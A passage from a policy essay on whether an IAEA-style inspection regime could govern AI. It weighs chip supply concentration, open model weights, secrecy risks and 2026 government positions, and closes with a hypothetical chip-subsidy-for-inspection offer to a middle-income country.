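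The IAEA knows it is looking for nuclear material being diverted to weapons, but governments have not agreed on what AI work an inspection agreement would prohibit. They haven't even agreed on which AI models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of the seventeen jurisdictions that define the models they regulate, fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold. An inspection agreement would therefore have to begin with something narrow. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons probably has the best chance of being accepted, because most countries have already renounced the weapons themselves.

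The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the nuclear market. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print the best chips. But a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip works for years without its maker's help, so the supplier's leverage over the buyer comes from the prospect of newer chips. O'Keefe also expected his plan to be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside it.

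Software is far harder to control than chips, because anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it at almost no cost and its developer can't recall it. Dennis and colleagues reported that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. A country that only wants to use AI may therefore have little reason to accept inspection, but one that wants to train its own large models still needs chips.

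Civilian and prohibited work are also harder to tell apart with AI. At a centrifuge plant, inspectors can measure the uranium's enrichment to tell reactor fuel from bomb material. But the same chips can train a translation model and then a hacking tool without leaving any trace that a detector could find. AI also has many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe conceded, so inspectors would spend most of their time examining harmless work.

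Inspecting AI also puts secrets at greater risk than nuclear inspection does. At the Resende enrichment plant, inspectors can check the uranium without seeing the centrifuge bearings. In AI, inspectors often need to examine the same data and weights that competitors would like to steal. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an engineer who glimpses a centrifuge must still build one. Trager and colleagues warned that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain the leading developers' technology.

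This objection matters less for the countries that would receive benefits, because few of them have advanced models to steal. It matters most for the United States and China if they accept inspection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the START treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement between the leading powers. Under START, the two superpowers limited their long-range nuclear weapons and inspected each other. Inspection under benefit-sharing plans would not be mutual unless the supplier also opened its own data centres, as Australia opens its nuclear sites.

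### What governments have said

Since 2025, governments' public arguments have mostly been about access to AI, and few have addressed exchanging that access for inspection. India put equal access at the centre of the agenda at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that July, also dealt with the gap between the AI superpowers and the rest of the world, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

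The Third World Network reports that two civil-society coalitions in developing countries accused the AI industry of having "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", citing poorly paid labour and the minerals, land, energy and water that the industry takes from poorer countries. On this view, these countries already contribute to AI, and it is unreasonable to ask them to grant inspection rights as well.

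China has made the most direct appeal to these governments. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented a new China-led cooperation organisation aimed at the Global South, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. China has promised training places, cooperation centres and technology transfers. Asia Times considers the signed agreement real progress but thinks the harder test is whether the promised help arrives. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, see a danger of dependence and want cooperation agreements to include clauses against lock-in. They say developing countries need the ability to test models themselves more than "seats at the table".

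Most of the proposals depend on a global regulatory body, which the United States opposes. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued against such a body and said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. France called for an international framework, and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Arab News reports that the United States accepts voluntary coordination but rejects any authority above the state. It does set conditions of its own, however. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica as open only to countries that align themselves politically, a condition that Argentina met without accepting inspection.

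Advocates of a bargain have answered some of these objections. In response to the charge of coercion, O'Keefe says recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when governments decide what to share. Dennis and colleagues would start with help that carries little risk, such as internet connections, to build trust before anyone negotiates over advanced systems. To address concerns about sovereignty, ICT4Peace limits the binding rules to extreme risks. These measures would make an offer more attractive without changing who owns the chips.

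The heads of two leading American developers also spoke to the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models and better ways to verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "no one person or company or country" should impose its worldview through the most powerful models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race.

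Altman has since told his staff that an agency like the IAEA was one of three possible futures. It would test systems, carry out audits and track the use of computing power and energy, and it would need China's cooperation. He also said that OpenAI must not fall behind its rivals, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, citing The Information. If that account is accurate, companies may support inspection in principle but are unlikely to slow down before it exists.

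### An offer to a middle-income country

Suppose a supplier offers a middle-income country 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips at half price for a national computing centre, along with cheap access to an advanced model and training for engineers. In return, the country admits inspectors at a day's notice. The parts of this offer come from the proposals, but the figures are invented.

| Part of the offer | What the country gains | What it reveals | Where else it could get it |
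|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at half price | Computing power for universities, hospitals and local companies | How many chips it has, where they are, how much power they use and who uses them | Chips at full price if American rules allow, rented computing abroad, or Chinese chips |
| Training its own models | Models in local languages, built for local needs | Training records, and perhaps the data and the finished model | The same chips bought without the subsidy |
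| Cheap access to an advanced model | Better public services without the cost of building a model | To the supplier, what its ministries ask the model | Ordinary subscriptions, or open models |
| Training for engineers | People who can run the centre and test models | Almost nothing | Universities abroad, or the places China has promised |

The exchange in the first row of the table is fairly good. Each H200 uses up to 700 watts, so the chips should draw about 1.4 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the meters showed a third of that for months, inspectors would ask whether some chips were idle or had left the country. The country would reveal little by answering, unless it was reselling chips.

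Inspection would expose more sensitive information if the country trained its own models. It might train a hospital model on patients' records and a tax office model on citizens' accounts. The country could reasonably refuse to show this data to foreigners and ask for the fingerprint method or a sealed machine instead. Brazil took a similar position at Resende, though to protect an industrial secret rather than its citizens' privacy.

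Subsidised access is worth more to a poor country than to a richer one. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about 18 dollars a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. The supplier could also withdraw this access overnight, whereas to take back chips it would have to send someone to collect them.

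A country that only wants to use AI should probably decline the inspections, since open models and rented computing power would give it most of what it needs. A country that wants to train large models has fewer alternatives and more reason to accept. It should ask for deliveries on fixed dates, inspectors who answer to more governments than the supplier's, and a written limit on what they may examine. Without that limit, a supplier that was first allowed only to count chips could ask to see the country's data a few years later.
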